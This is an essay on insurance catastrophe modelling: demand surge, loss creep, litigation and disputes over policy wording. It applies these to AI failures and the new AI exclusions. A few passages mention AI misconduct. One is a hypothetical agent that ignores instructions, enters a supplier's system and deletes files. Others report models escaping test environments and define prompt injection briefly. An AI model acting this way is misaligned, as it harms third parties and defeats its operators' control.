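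Suppose the insurer with the shared supplier holds the full $3.05 billion it needs for a 1-in-200 year, with a fifth of it in shares. If the disaster cuts share prices by 30%, the insurer loses $183 million and can no longer pay every claim. The shortfall is modest because most of the money is not in shares. The reinsurers it relies on may be short of money at the same time, because their shares have fallen too.

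Shares could also fall before any disaster. If investors lost faith in AI, insurers would have less capital to back their AI policies, and some of their customers would be failing and cutting back on safety.

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a storm in Florida has little effect on their other investments. That independence was never complete, and Kousky and Cooke mention a catastrophe bond that had already missed an interest payment. A bond covering an AI catastrophe would be much less independent of investors' other holdings. A pension fund that held one alongside shares could lose on both at once, so it would want a higher coupon than on a hurricane bond with the same chance of loss.

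## Costs that grow after the event

When many claims arrive at once, each claim can also become more expensive. A roofer who would fix a torn roof within a week at the usual rate after a small storm may charge more after a hurricane, when thousands of homeowners need repairs. Demand surge is the rise in the cost of repairing the same damage after a large disaster compared with a small one. Olsen's *Demand Surge Following Earthquakes* gives a range of 20% to 50% for reported increases.

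When repairs cost more, a fixed deductible makes the insurer's payment rise by a larger percentage than the repair bill. If a $10,000 repair costs $12,000 instead, a customer with a $5,000 deductible still pays $5,000, so the insurer's payment rises 40%, from $5,000 to $7,000. A fixed limit on reinsurance has a similar effect on the company that buys it. In the first section's example, a company had cover for $15 billion of loss above its first $5 billion, and event C cost $20 billion. Verisk estimates that demand surge could add 23% to the cost of a 1-in-100 American tropical cyclone. If it added 23% to event C, the loss would be $24.6 billion and the company's own share would rise from $5 billion to $9.6 billion.

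Demand surge is one cause of loss creep, the upward revision of an event's insured loss in the months and years after it. Late claims, lawsuits and poor first estimates also contribute, and in the two worst recent cases they probably contributed more than demand surge did.

### How AIR models demand surge

Vendors usually multiply the repair cost by a factor between 1.0 and 1.6, according to Olsen. Hibbeln, Gürtler and Döhrmann complained in *Insured Loss Inflation* (2017) that vendors disclosed neither their models nor the evidence behind them. AIR Worldwide later explained most of the steps in a document for clients, *AIR Demand Surge Function* (2020).

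AIR's factor depends on the loss to the whole insurance industry, because builders' prices depend on the total demand for repairs. If an event costs the industry $5 billion or less ($2 billion in Alaska and Hawaii), the factor is 1, because AIR assumes local builders can do the extra work at normal prices. Just above the threshold, the factor rises steeply, because it may not yet be worth bringing in outside workers and local ones can charge more. At larger losses, higher wages attract outside workers, so the factor rises more slowly and eventually levels off. AIR estimates that if the 1994 Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles again today, the loss would be $49 billion and the surge about 21%.

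These figures apply to buildings. AIR adds nothing for contents such as furniture, whose prices hardly change after a storm. It adds much more for lost income and hotel bills, which keep growing while customers wait for repairs.

A second storm makes the shortage worse if it hits while builders are still repairing damage from the first. AIR divides the United States into 12 regions and adds up losses from nearby events in the same region. A loss counts in full if the two events are within 30 days of each other, at 75% up to 60 days, at 50% up to 120 days and at 25% up to 180 days. Two $4 billion storms 45 days apart therefore count as $4 billion + 0.75 × $4 billion = $7 billion, which is enough to cause a surge, although neither storm would cause one alone. If they were 150 days apart, they would count as exactly $5 billion, and AIR would add nothing for surge.

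Four hurricanes hit Florida within 45 days in 2004 and cost around $6 billion each. Under AIR's weights, the last one counts as part of a $22.5 billion event.

AIR admits that the curve needed "a high degree of judgment". It is based mainly on Hurricane Andrew, Northridge and the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, with no data for the most extreme events. AIR points out that its 21% for Northridge is close to the 20% that insurers reported, but this is weak support because Northridge was one of the few events AIR had when it developed the curve. To test the effect of an error in the curve, AIR raised the building factor by 25%. The industry's 1-in-100 loss rose by only 4.8%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in a hurricane model. But the test changes only the curve's height, and the next few disasters suggest that its shape may also be wrong.

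### Why repairs cost more

Anna Olsen and Keith Porter studied disasters from the fourteenth century onwards and proposed seven explanations for demand surge. Olsen lists them as the total amount of repair work, the cost of labour, materials and equipment, the timing of reconstruction, contractors' fees, the state of the economy, how insurers handle claims, and insurers' decisions about what to pay. After the Charleston earthquake of 1886, for example, bricklayers demanded $5 a day, 67% more than before, and some homeowners put off replastering until wages came down.

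Olsen and Porter (2011), in *On the contribution of reconstruction labor wages and material prices*, tested the most commonly cited explanation, that wages and material prices rise after a disaster. They took the prices that insurance adjusters use for typical repairs, such as roofing, window glass and carpets, in 52 cities on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, and compared July prices with those of the following January over nine hurricane seasons. Labour costs rose with wind strength and the number of storms nearby, while material prices barely changed with either. For a typical house, their model predicts that total repair costs rise by 1% to 25%, give or take ten percentage points.

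The model explains only about half of the variation. Costs also rose or fell by up to 20% in cities that no serious storm had hit, so a rise after a disaster does not prove that the disaster caused it.

AIR found the same pattern in Lee County, Florida, after Hurricane Charley in 2004. Roofers' hourly rates rose 42% in one quarter, from $50.74 to $72.05, compared with 6.1% nationally. The price of roofing materials barely changed. Suppliers can ship shingles from the next state overnight, but roofers need higher pay to leave home for six months. Labour makes up 71% of the cost of a new roof covering, so the covering became about 25% more expensive.

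Repair costs also rise more when builders were already busy before the storm. *Arising from the Ruins*, a study of 9,009 local catastrophes in the United States between 2002 and 2010, found that wages rose by as much as 50%. The rise was larger where construction was already booming and smaller where unemployment was high. It was also larger when there were more insurance claims, perhaps because insurers check claims less carefully when they have too many. After two windstorms in France in 1999, insurers did not verify claims below a set size.

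Economic conditions may explain why Florida's repair costs jumped in 2004 but not in 2017. AIR Worldwide's *Insights into Economic Demand Surge After Hurricanes Harvey and Irma* (2020) found that costs rose 4% in Texas after Harvey and 5% in Florida after Irma, compared with 3% nationally. The Florida storms of 2004 were comparable to Irma, but they struck during a housing boom. A curve that estimates the rise in costs from the size of the loss alone would predict similar increases for both years. AIR suggested letting users adjust the curve for economic conditions, and Verisk now recommends the same.

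### Northridge and Katrina

The 20% for Northridge is the increase insurers reported in the cost of settling claims. Competition kept material prices in Los Angeles flat. A structural engineer told Olsen that contractors had so much work that they didn't mind losing a job, so they sometimes bid perhaps twice their normal price. Insurers also ran short of claims adjusters and brought in people from other states, some of whom had never assessed earthquake damage.

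Estimates for Katrina vary more. Olsen cites vendors' figures of 10% to 40%, and Hibbeln and colleagues cite the reinsurer Munich Re's estimate of 30% to 40% for the building trades involved.

The evidence from Louisiana does not fit any of these figures well. Labour prices there rose much less than AIR expected after a record loss. AIR says this was because rebuilding was slow or never started, particularly in flooded New Orleans, where many residents had left and others were waiting for money. Eighteen months after Katrina, a local union leader said, "We're ready to answer the call, but the call hasn't come yet." AIR therefore left out Louisiana and used Mississippi and Alabama when it compared Katrina with its curve.

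The explanation is plausible, but it means AIR checked the curve against Katrina without the state that suffered the most damage. It also suggests that a very large disaster can weaken demand surge by driving away the people who would pay for repairs. Insurers still paid for the delay. AIR estimated that labour shortages raised claims for lost income and living expenses by about 63% after Katrina, compared with 21% after the 2004 hurricanes.

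### Typhoon Jebi

Typhoon Jebi struck Japan near Osaka on 4 September 2018. Five days later, AIR Worldwide's *Typhoon Jebi* (2018) estimated the insured loss at $2.3 billion to $4.5 billion, excluding demand surge, business interruption and the cost of handling claims. RMS (2018) estimated $3 billion to $5.5 billion and did not expect costs to grow much after the event.

Japanese insurers had paid $5.5 billion for Typhoon Jebi by November 2018 and $9.1 billion by March 2019, according to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *The surprise loss creep from Typhoon Jebi* (2019). Later in 2019 their payments reached $9.9 billion, and Artemis' *Loss creep evident in combined $14.5bn Jebi, Trami, Japan rains claims* (2019) put the expected loss for the whole market at around $15 billion, about three times the first estimates.

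Demand surge was part of the reason. Typhoon Trami arrived less than a month after Jebi, when surveyors and repairers were already scarce, and many householders claimed months late. But demand surge cannot be the whole explanation, because even the largest factor vendors normally use, 1.6, would have raised the top of RMS's range to only $8.8 billion.

Some of the error came from estimates of the storm itself. AIR Worldwide revised its estimate of Jebi's winds in November 2018. Karen Clark's firm, which put the loss above $15 billion, argued that the size of the loss should not have surprised modellers, since the typhoon had hit Japan's second most densely populated area (reported by Insurance Business). The argument is fair, although Clark's firm sells a competing model.

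RMS took more account of rising costs the next year, including them in its estimate for Typhoon Faxai partly because builders were busy preparing for the Tokyo Olympics (RMS, 2019). A month later it allowed for the overlap between Faxai and Typhoon Hagibis. But AIR still had no demand surge curve for Japan in 2020, and told clients they could use the American one.

### Hurricane Irma

Hurricane Irma crossed Florida on 10 September 2017. A week later the state regulator had counted nearly $2 billion in insured losses, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida’s Insured Losses From Irma Reach Nearly $2B and Growing* (2017). News4Jax (2017), Artemis' *Hurricane Irma claims paid data reaches $17.44bn in Florida* and BDO's *The Impact of Hurricanes on Florida Insurance Claims* give later counts.

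| Date of count | Insured losses reported in Florida | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Nearly $2 billion | Insurance Journal |
| November 2017 | $5.9 billion | News4Jax |
| November 2018 | $11.1 billion | Artemis |
| January 2020 | $17.4 billion | Artemis |
| November 2020 | $20.7 billion | BDO |

The early counts were bound to be low because people were still filing claims. Forecasts of the final cost are a better test, and they were also too low. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, the state's reinsurance fund, first expected to pay up to $5.1 billion (Insurance Journal, 2017). By May 2018 it expected to pay only $2 billion (Insurance Journal, 2018). It had paid $7.5 billion by May 2025, according to its *Retention and Cash Build-Up Factor* (2025).

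Milliman's *The Florida property insurance market ran aground. Can the ship be righted?* (2023) compares four Florida insurers' forecasts of their own final losses. Between June 2018 and 2022, the forecast that grew least doubled, and the one that grew most nearly quadrupled. Labour prices caused little of the growth, as AIR found they had risen only modestly.

Milliman blames Florida's legal rules. Homeowners could transfer their insurance benefits to a contractor, who then billed the insurer directly and could sue it. An insurer that lost in court had to pay the customer's lawyers, but a customer who lost did not have to pay the insurer's. Juries could also multiply the lawyers' fees in difficult cases, and a 2017 court ruling made this possible in nearly all of them. Contractors and lawyers learned that minor damage could justify a new roof. In 2021 Florida had 7% of American property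 insurance claims and 76% of the lawsuits.

Late claims were the most likely to end in court. One insurer, HCI, reported that lawsuits followed 9% of claims filed in the first year, 34% in the second and more than half in the third. BDO contrasts Irma with Hurricane Michael, which destroyed houses in the Florida Panhandle in 2018. Irma's 1.13 million claims averaged about $18,000, while Michael's 159,000 averaged about $57,000. Lawyers have less room to argue over a destroyed house than over a damaged roof, which they can claim needs replacing.

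The low first estimates may also reflect weak incentives. BDO points out that reinsurers were paying for most of the growth in losses, so insurers may have tracked their total losses less closely early on.

Ten Florida insurers with about 16% of the market became insolvent between October 2019 and February 2023, nine of them before Hurricane Ian struck in September 2022. Milliman cites an estimate that Irma was a 1-in-15 to 1-in-20-year storm, although the state's insurers normally had reinsurance for a 1-in-130-year storm. United, the last of the ten to fail, had added $150 million to its Irma loss in one quarter of 2021, according to Artemis (2021). Other storms and more expensive reinsurance also contributed to the failures. A model that predicted Irma's wind and repair costs exactly would still have missed most of the growth in claims.

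### Repairing the damage from an AI failure

Nobody has measured demand surge after an AI failure, so the case for or against it rests on argument. The people in short supply would be forensic investigators, who work out what a system did, and incident responders, who get businesses running again. Unlike roofers, many of them can work from another country, which helps if the failure is local. If it affects businesses everywhere, there is no unaffected region to borrow from. AIR's 12 regions would become one, and two unrelated incidents on different continents could compete for the same people.

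Waiting for an investigator could cost firms more than any rise in investigators' fees. Suppose the world's investigators can handle a steady 500 firms a week, and each firm loses $50,000 a week until its investigation is finished. If 500 firms are affected, the average wait is half a week and the total lost income is $12.5 million. If 5,000 are affected, the average wait is five weeks and the total is $1.25 billion. Ten times as many firms lose a hundred times as much money, even if fees stay the same. Waiting periods and policy limits would reduce the insurers' share. A firm can pay in advance for a place at the front of the queue, but that does not increase the number of investigators.

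Hardware might also run short, although most AI failures would not damage it. After hurricanes, materials stayed cheap because suppliers elsewhere could send more. Computer parts come from fewer places, which is why the Thai floods made hard disk drives expensive. An attack that wrecked servers around the world could raise hardware prices in a similar way.

The best reason to expect a smaller surge is that software fixes are easy to copy. A developer can write a patch once and send it to every customer, as CrowdStrike did, whereas a roofer has to repair each roof separately. AI can also supply some of the missing labour. An insurer or response firm that uses AI agents to search computer logs or sort claims can add a thousand agents far more easily than it can train a thousand investigators.

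Both advantages depend on what has failed. If the fault is in a widely used AI model, the developer or a regulator may have to withdraw it, and the agents that run on it would stop working when businesses needed them for repairs. Response firms could switch to another provider, unless that provider was overloaded or its models had the same weakness.

A patch also does not correct what the model did before anyone noticed the fault. If a hospital had relied on the model's bad advice for a year, someone would have to review a year of patients' records, and people would probably want doctors to do it. Like roofing, that work needs skilled labor for each case and cannot be copied the way software can. Demand surge therefore seems likely to be small after a short outage but could be severe after a long period of undetected errors.

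### Lawsuits over AI

Litigation looks like a worse source of loss creep for AI than for hurricanes. Homeowners' claims normally settle within a year or two, which is why insurers were surprised by how long Irma's claims took. A claim against an AI developer would often be a lawsuit from the start, and the victims might not discover the harm for years. An insurer estimating the loss a month after the event would not know how many people would sue or what courts would award.

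American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in the last of those years. CSIS takes these figures from Testudo Global, which sells insurance against such lawsuits. The first figure is so large mostly because there were very few of these lawsuits in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A count of lawsuits also doesn't measure the size of awards, and use of AI grew very quickly over the same period, so the chance that a particular user sues may not have risen. Even so, an insurer that estimated next year's legal costs from the average of the last few years would probably set them too low.

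Florida's experience may not carry over directly to AI. Its claims grew under unusual rules on lawyers' fees and transferred benefits. The legislature abolished both for new property policies in December 2022, but that was more than five years after Irma, and the change did not apply to existing claims. Courts and legislatures are still working out who is liable for harm caused by AI, so the rules could change between an incident and its last settlement, which could raise or lower the final cost.

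Policy limits cap what insurers pay on the largest awards. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS. If an award against it rose from $1 billion to $3 billion, its insurers would pay nothing extra. OpenAI would bear the increase, and victims would bear any part it could not pay.

Policy limits would do little to stop many small claims from growing, as Hurricane Irma's did. Suppose a faulty model harms the customers of 10,000 businesses, each with $1 million of cover, and insurers first expect to pay $100,000 per business. If that amount triples to $300,000 over three years, no business reaches its limit, but the insurers' total cost rises from $1 billion to $3 billion.

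## Disputes over what the policy covers

The calculations for the faulty model and its 10,000 businesses assume that every policy covers harm done by AI and that each limit applies once. The policy-terms module of a catastrophe model likewise treats each policy's deductible, limit and covered perils as settled inputs. After several of the largest disasters, insurers and customers disagreed about what the policies meant, and the courts took years to decide.

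### One attack or two

In July 2001 Larry Silverstein's property company leased the World Trade Center for 99 years and bought about $3.5 billion of cover from some two dozen insurers. The limit applied to each "occurrence", the policy's term for a single event. Both sides agreed that the destruction on 11 September cost far more than $3.5 billion. The insurers owed up to $3.5 billion if the two plane crashes counted as one occurrence and up to $7 billion if they counted as two.

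Only one insurer had issued a final policy by the day of the attack. The rest had signed temporary agreements, so the courts had to work out which wording each had accepted. According to the federal appeals court in New York in *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003), the broker, Willis, had circulated a draft that treated losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes" as a single occurrence. Travelers had sent back its own form, which didn't define "occurrence". The court ruled that the attack was one occurrence under the Willis draft. For insurers not bound by that definition, it left a jury to decide how many occurrences there had been.

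Two jury trials and an appeal followed, according to Mondaq's *9/11* (2006). The first jury found that nine of twelve insurers, and all twenty Lloyd's syndicates that took part, had agreed to the Willis draft. The second found that the attack was two occurrences for nine other insurers, a verdict worth up to $1.1 billion more to Silverstein (Pasich, *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision*, 2005). Five of those nine insurers had defined an occurrence as losses arising from one "event" but had not defined "event". The appeals court held in 2006 that the word could reasonably mean the whole coordinated attack or a single crash, and it upheld both verdicts.

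That meant Silverstein could collect at most $4.68 billion, a third more than a single limit. Claims Journal reported that seven insurers settled the last disputed claims for $2 billion in May 2007, after almost six years of litigation and hundreds of millions of dollars in legal costs.

Willis had written its definition of an occurrence to help customers. If two related fires each do $3 million of damage and the deductible is $1 million, the customer bears only one deductible if the fires count as one occurrence, and the insurer pays $5 million instead of $4 million. Insurers therefore generally preferred to count each physical cause separately, as an expert witness for Silverstein testified. Once the loss exceeds the limit for one occurrence, it is the customer who gains from counting separately. A modeller who had foreseen both crashes and valued the buildings correctly would still have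 needed to know which form each insurer had signed to predict the payouts.

### Wind, water and fire

After the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, insurers and policyholders disputed whether fire policies covered the losses. The usual policy lapsed if any part of the building fell for a reason other than fire, and some policies also excluded fires caused by earthquakes. Insurers could have used these clauses to contest a large share of the claims. Some German and Austrian companies refused to pay, and other insurers insisted on a discount of about a quarter, but many paid in full. Cuthbert Heath, an underwriter at Lloyd's, told his agent to pay every policyholder regardless of the policy terms. In all, insurers paid roughly $200 million.

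Insurers paid partly out of generosity, but also because the fire had burned most of the evidence of earthquake damage and they would have had to prove their case to a jury of San Franciscans. An army officer also reported being told that people were setting fire to their damaged houses because their insurance did not cover earthquakes. A modeller who had applied the exclusions as written would have greatly underestimated the insured loss.

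Katrina raised the same problem a century later. Homeowners' policies covered wind and excluded flood, but on the Mississippi coast the storm often brought both to the same house and left only a concrete slab. Suppose wind did $60,000 of damage to a $200,000 house and the surge then destroyed it. The insurer might owe $60,000 for the wind damage alone. It might owe nothing, because many policies excluded water damage even if another cause contributed "concurrently or in any sequence". It might owe the full $200,000 if it had to prove how much of the damage was flood and could not.

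Courts reached versions of all three answers. In January 2007 a federal judge in Mississippi awarded one couple their full policy limit of $223,292 because State Farm had not shown how much of the loss flooding had caused, though an appeals court later ordered a new trial. Within weeks of the award, State Farm agreed to pay about $80 million to some 640 policyholders. In August 2007 the federal appeals court for the region upheld the "in any sequence" clause against a family who had claimed more than $130,000 from Nationwide and won $1,228. Two years later the Mississippi Supreme Court held that a later flood could not cancel an insurer's duty to pay for wind damage already done.

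In New Orleans the dispute was over the word "flood". A federal judge ruled in November 2006 that in several insurers' policies it could be read to mean only a natural flood, which would leave the insurers liable for water that came through badly built levees. The appeals court reversed the ruling nine months later, and Louisiana's Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court in 2008. If the first ruling had stood, private insurers could have paid billions of dollars more for Katrina.

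### Cover for a pandemic

Business interruption insurance normally pays only when something damages the customer's property. Some British policies also covered interruption caused by a notifiable disease (one that doctors must report to the authorities), typically within 25 miles of the premises. Insurers had in mind a local outbreak that closed a hotel for a fortnight. In March 2020 the government closed pubs, restaurants and shops across the country, and firms with these policies claimed.

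The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers' conduct in Britain, brought a test case on 21 sample policies from eight insurers. It estimated that the result could affect 700 types of policy, 60 insurers and 370,000 customers. The insurers argued that the government would have closed businesses nationwide whether or not anyone near a particular pub had been ill, so the local cases made no difference to the pub's loss. By that reasoning, no local group of cases anywhere had caused the closure.

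The UK Supreme Court rejected the argument in January 2021. It compared the cases of illness to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No single push was necessary, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody caused the fall. The court held that every case before the closure was an equal cause of it, so a firm needed only one case within the radius set by its policy. By 2022 insurers had paid more than £1 billion.

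To reach that result, the court had to overrule a decision about Hurricane Katrina. An arbitration panel in 2009 and an English judge in 2010 had held that a luxury hotel in New Orleans could not recover income it would have lost anyway because of the damage to the city around it. The judge and one of the arbitrators had since joined the Supreme Court, and both sat on the pandemic case and agreed that they had been wrong. Anyone who modelled British business interruption between 2010 and 2020 therefore had good legal authority for a rule that the court later rejected.

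American insurers fared much better. In 2006, after the SARS epidemic, the industry body that drafts standard forms had written a virus exclusion, and many policies included it. Even where it was missing, courts mostly sided with insurers, reasoning that a virus does not physically damage a building. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association estimated that small firms alone were losing more than $200 billion a month, when the whole insurance industry had a surplus of about $800 billion.

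### Merck and the war exclusion

On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya reached the drug company Merck through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck's property policies covered up to $1.75 billion of losses above a $150 million deductible. They expressly covered the corruption of computer data but excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultant concluded that people working for Russia had very probably carried out the attack, and most of the insurers refused to pay.

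When *Merck & Co. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023) reached the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, eight insurers remained and $699 million was in dispute. The insurers argued that "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will. The judges held that the exclusion required military action. They found that earlier courts had applied such clauses only in connection with a war or a military operation, as when a parachute flare from an aircraft burned down a milk plant near Saigon. The court did not need to decide whether Russia was responsible.

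The trial judge had said more bluntly that everyone in the business knew states carried out cyberattacks, but the insurers "did nothing to change the language". Courts read exclusions narrowly and require the insurer to prove that one applies, so an insurer that relies on an old exclusion to avoid covering a new hazard will probably lose.

New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the insurers' appeal, but they settled with Merck the night before the argument, in January 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). Insurance Journal reported that the terms are confidential. The court therefore never ruled on the clause, and insurers using the same wording elsewhere can still only guess how a court would interpret it.

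### Why these errors come in steps

If a damage curve is 10% too low, an insurer pays more than it expected on every house, and the error grows smoothly with the severity of the storm. A dispute over wording usually ends with the insurer either owing the money or not, and the answer applies to every policy with the same wording. Insurers copy standard forms from one another and from industry bodies, so the same wording can appear in most of a market's policies.

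Suppose an insurer has sold 10,000 policies, a disaster causes a disputed $100,000 loss on each, and its lawyers see a 20% chance that the courts will rule that the policies cover it. The expected payment is $200 million. If every policy had different wording and a different judge, the actual payment would be close to that, and even a 1-in-200 bad outcome would be only about $210 million. With one wording and one ruling, the insurer pays either nothing or $1 billion, so a modeller who enters the 20% as an average gets a $200 million payment that cannot occur.

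The ruling also applies to policies the insurer has already sold, sometimes many years earlier, and the insurer can't charge more for them now. The insurer can change the wording of the next policy, as insurers are now doing with AI.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Silent cover is cover for a risk that a policy neither names nor excludes. Britain's insurance regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2017), used the term for cyber risk, and most AI cover today is silent. When a doctor relies on a faulty AI summary and harms a patient, the malpractice policy probably pays, because it was written with doctors' mistakes in mind and does not mention software. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that several existing kinds of liability insurance already cover AI in this way. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*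 cites a report that puts more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI in silent cover. That figure is plausible but can only be rough, since nobody knows how courts would read the policies.

Insurers are now removing some of that cover. Verisk, which also drafts standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. One, CG 40 47, excludes injury, property damage and related claims "arising out of" generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images and code. Another, CG 40 48, excludes only claims such as defamation and copyright infringement in advertising. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability that extends to anyone's use of AI.

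More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests by April. Insurers can choose whether to attach an approved exclusion to a given policy, so these counts do not show how many businesses have lost cover. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and most customers had not checked their policies. Some British insurers are instead writing AI cover into their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

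For a few years, coverage for the same accident will vary widely between policies. If two hospitals buy the same faulty AI tool, one may have renewed its policy in December on the old wording and the other in February with an exclusion. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a split market with no clear standard yet. A modeller would need the wording of each policy. The exposure data that insurers send to model vendors for hurricanes contains deductibles and limits but rarely that wording.

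Insurers and customers can also disagree about what an exclusion covers. Verisk's forms concern generative AI, so the two sides could dispute whether the forms apply to a system that scores loan applications. American courts often read "arising out of" to require only some causal connection. If an engineer asks a chatbot to tidy the wording of a report, and the engineer's own miscalculation causes a bridge to collapse, the customer would argue that AI had nothing to do with the collapse, and the insurer would argue that the report arose out of AI.

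### One flaw and ten thousand claims

A software company sells an AI tool with a hidden flaw that harms 10,000 users. Its liability policy has a $100,000 deductible and a $25 million limit for each occurrence. The table shows what the insurer owes if a court counts the flaw as one occurrence, and what it owes if the court counts each harmed user as a separate occurrence. The last column adds an aggregate limit, which caps the insurer's total payments for the year at $50 million.

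| Average claim | Total harm | One occurrence | 10,000 occurrences | 10,000 occurrences, with aggregate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $500 million | $25 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $300,000 | $3 billion | $25 million | $2 billion | $50 million |

The insured company wants 10,000 claims counted as one occurrence if they are small, because each would otherwise fall below the deductible, and as 10,000 occurrences if they are large. As with the World Trade Center, neither side can know which reading it will prefer until the loss has happened.

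Courts have no settled way to count occurrences. Most American states look for the underlying cause, which favours treating all the harm from one flaw as one occurrence. New York courts ask whether the injuries were close in time and place and part of one unbroken chain. Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Rules That Series of Related Events Constitutes Three Separate Accidents* (2015) describes a strict ruling under this test. A truck's dump box hit an overpass and came off, and vehicles then ran into the box. The court counted three accidents, although they happened within a short time and one led to the next. Injuries to ten thousand users in different cities over several months would look even less like one accident. In 2007 New York's highest court treated asbestos claims against General Electric as separate occurrences, which kept the company from reaching its higher layers of cover.

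English judges have also been reluctant to attribute all losses to one origin. After the pandemic test case, the pub company Stonegate and its insurers went to court over how many times a £2.5 million limit applied. In 2022 the judge rejected the suggestion that the first human infection in Wuhan was the single occurrence behind all the losses, ruling that it was too remote. He also refused to give each pub its own limit. A court might likewise find a developer's training run too remote from injuries that happened months later.

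An aggregate limit removes most of the problem for one company's policy. It does not help an insurer whose 10,000 customers each have their own policy, because the insurer's reinsurance may still depend on whether the claims count as one event or many. Suppose each customer's claim is $300,000, or $3 billion in total, and the reinsurers pay everything above $500 million per event. The insurer bears $500 million if the claims count as one event, but the whole $3 billion if they count as 10,000 events, because no single claim comes near $500 million. For hurricanes, contracts often settle this with a clause that adds together all losses within a fixed period, such as 72 hours, but a period that short would not include all the losses from an AI model that gives bad advice for a year.

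### Developer, deployer or user

An insurer also has to establish who caused the harm, because the developer, the business that deployed the system and the person who used it have different policies. Leung and colleagues point out that the same loss can look like professional negligence, a cyber intrusion, a crime or a faulty product, depending on which step in the chain someone focuses on. With silent cyber, the usual question was whether a computer attack was part of some other loss. With AI, it may be unclear whether the system caused the loss, was a tool someone used, was itself the defective product, or was only incidental.

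Insurers could dispute a claim for a fraud like the one on Arup, whose staff paid criminals after a faked video call. A cyber insurer could argue that nobody had broken into a computer, and a crime insurer could argue that the staff had paid willingly. An exclusion as broad as Berkley's could also rule out the claim, because the fraudsters used AI. Leung and colleagues raise a similar doubt about whether prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System", the phrase on which cyber cover may depend.

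Each insurer would have a reason to blame a different party, as wind and flood insurers had after Katrina. AI companies often keep logs of what a user asked and what the system answered. These logs may belong to a defendant, and they rarely show why a model produced an answer, but they should still give courts better evidence than in the Katrina cases, where the surge had washed away the proof of what the wind had done.

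### When an AI acts against instructions

Standard American liability policies cover accidents and exclude harm that the insured "expected or intended". Suppose a business tells an AI agent to tidy the company's records and touch nothing outside the company, but the agent gets into a supplier's system and deletes files there. A person who did this would be acting deliberately. But the agent is not the insured, so the test is what the business expected, and the business had forbidden the agent to do this.

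In 2018 California's Supreme Court held that a construction company could be covered for negligently hiring and supervising an employee who had abused a student, even though the abuse was deliberate. By that reasoning, if an AI acted against instructions, that would usually count as an accident for the company that deployed it.

Developers may find it harder to argue that harm was unexpected, because they publish tests in which their own models disobey. After models escaped from test environments in 2026, an insurer could argue that a developer expected similar failures. This argument is probably weak for rare failures, since courts generally ask whether the insured was nearly certain that harm would follow, and knowing of a small risk is not enough. It gets stronger as the measured failure rate rises, and it gives developers a reason to test less or record less.

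A clause written with hackers in mind can fail to cover damage caused by an AI agent. One clause in Merck's policies paid for lost income when computers failed, but only as "the direct result of a malicious act directed at" the company. If an agent crashed a network while trying to finish an ordinary task, no one could prove malice, and the act may not have been directed at anyone. The customer would have to rely on another part of the policy.

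### How long clear wording takes

Insurers can reply that the policy wording can settle all these questions before a loss. Drug makers' policies often include a batch clause, which treats all claims from one defective batch as a single occurrence, and an insurer could treat claims from one version of an AI model the same way. The policy could also state whether an AI agent's acts count as accidents and which kinds of system it excludes. The American virus exclusion of 2006 shows that this can work, since it was available fourteen years before insurers needed it.

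Cyber insurance is the best evidence of how long it takes to clarify what policies cover. The Prudential Regulation Authority began reviewing insurers' cyber exposure in October 2015 and published its expectations on silent cover in July 2017, eight days after the NotPetya attack. In January 2019 it asked insurers for action plans, according to Marsh, a broker. *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) then required policies in the Lloyd's market to make clear whether they covered cyber losses, beginning with property insurance in January 2020. The last of four phases took effect in July 2021 (Lloyd's, 2022), nearly six years after the review began.

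Insurers took longer to revise the war exclusion. A Lloyd's trade association had drafted new clauses, but brokers and customers resisted them and comparatively few insurers insisted on them, according to Howden's *State-sponsored Cyber Attacks*. Lloyd's then required every standalone cyber policy to exclude state-backed attacks from 31 March 2023, almost six years after NotPetya. The new clauses have brought a new argument over which state was behind an attack. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons notes that if no government has named a culprit, the insurer must prove who was responsible.

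AI exclusions have arrived faster. Regulators had approved most of the requests for them within three and a half years of ChatGPT's release. But excluding a risk is easier than stating clearly what a policy covers. CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about twenty years to mature, and the specialist AI policies that state what they cover are still small.

Abraham and Sharkey expect these policies to grow as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States, and they think the worries about insuring AI are exaggerated or unwarranted. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw a more pessimistic lesson from the cyber market, where insurers have excluded some of the worst events, such as state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure, and strictly limited how much cover they sell. Both accounts can be right,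 because the market for everyday AI mistakes may well thrive while clearer wording excludes the rare, very large losses and leaves them with the victims or the government.

That would make the insurer's error in steps smaller, at least on new policies. Old policies keep their original wording, and many liability policies cover harm that happened while they were in force, even if the victim sues a decade later, as insurers learned from asbestos. An insurer that excluded AI at every renewal in 2026 could still be in court in the 2030s over whether the harm covered by a 2024 policy that never mentioned AI counts as one accident or ten thousand.

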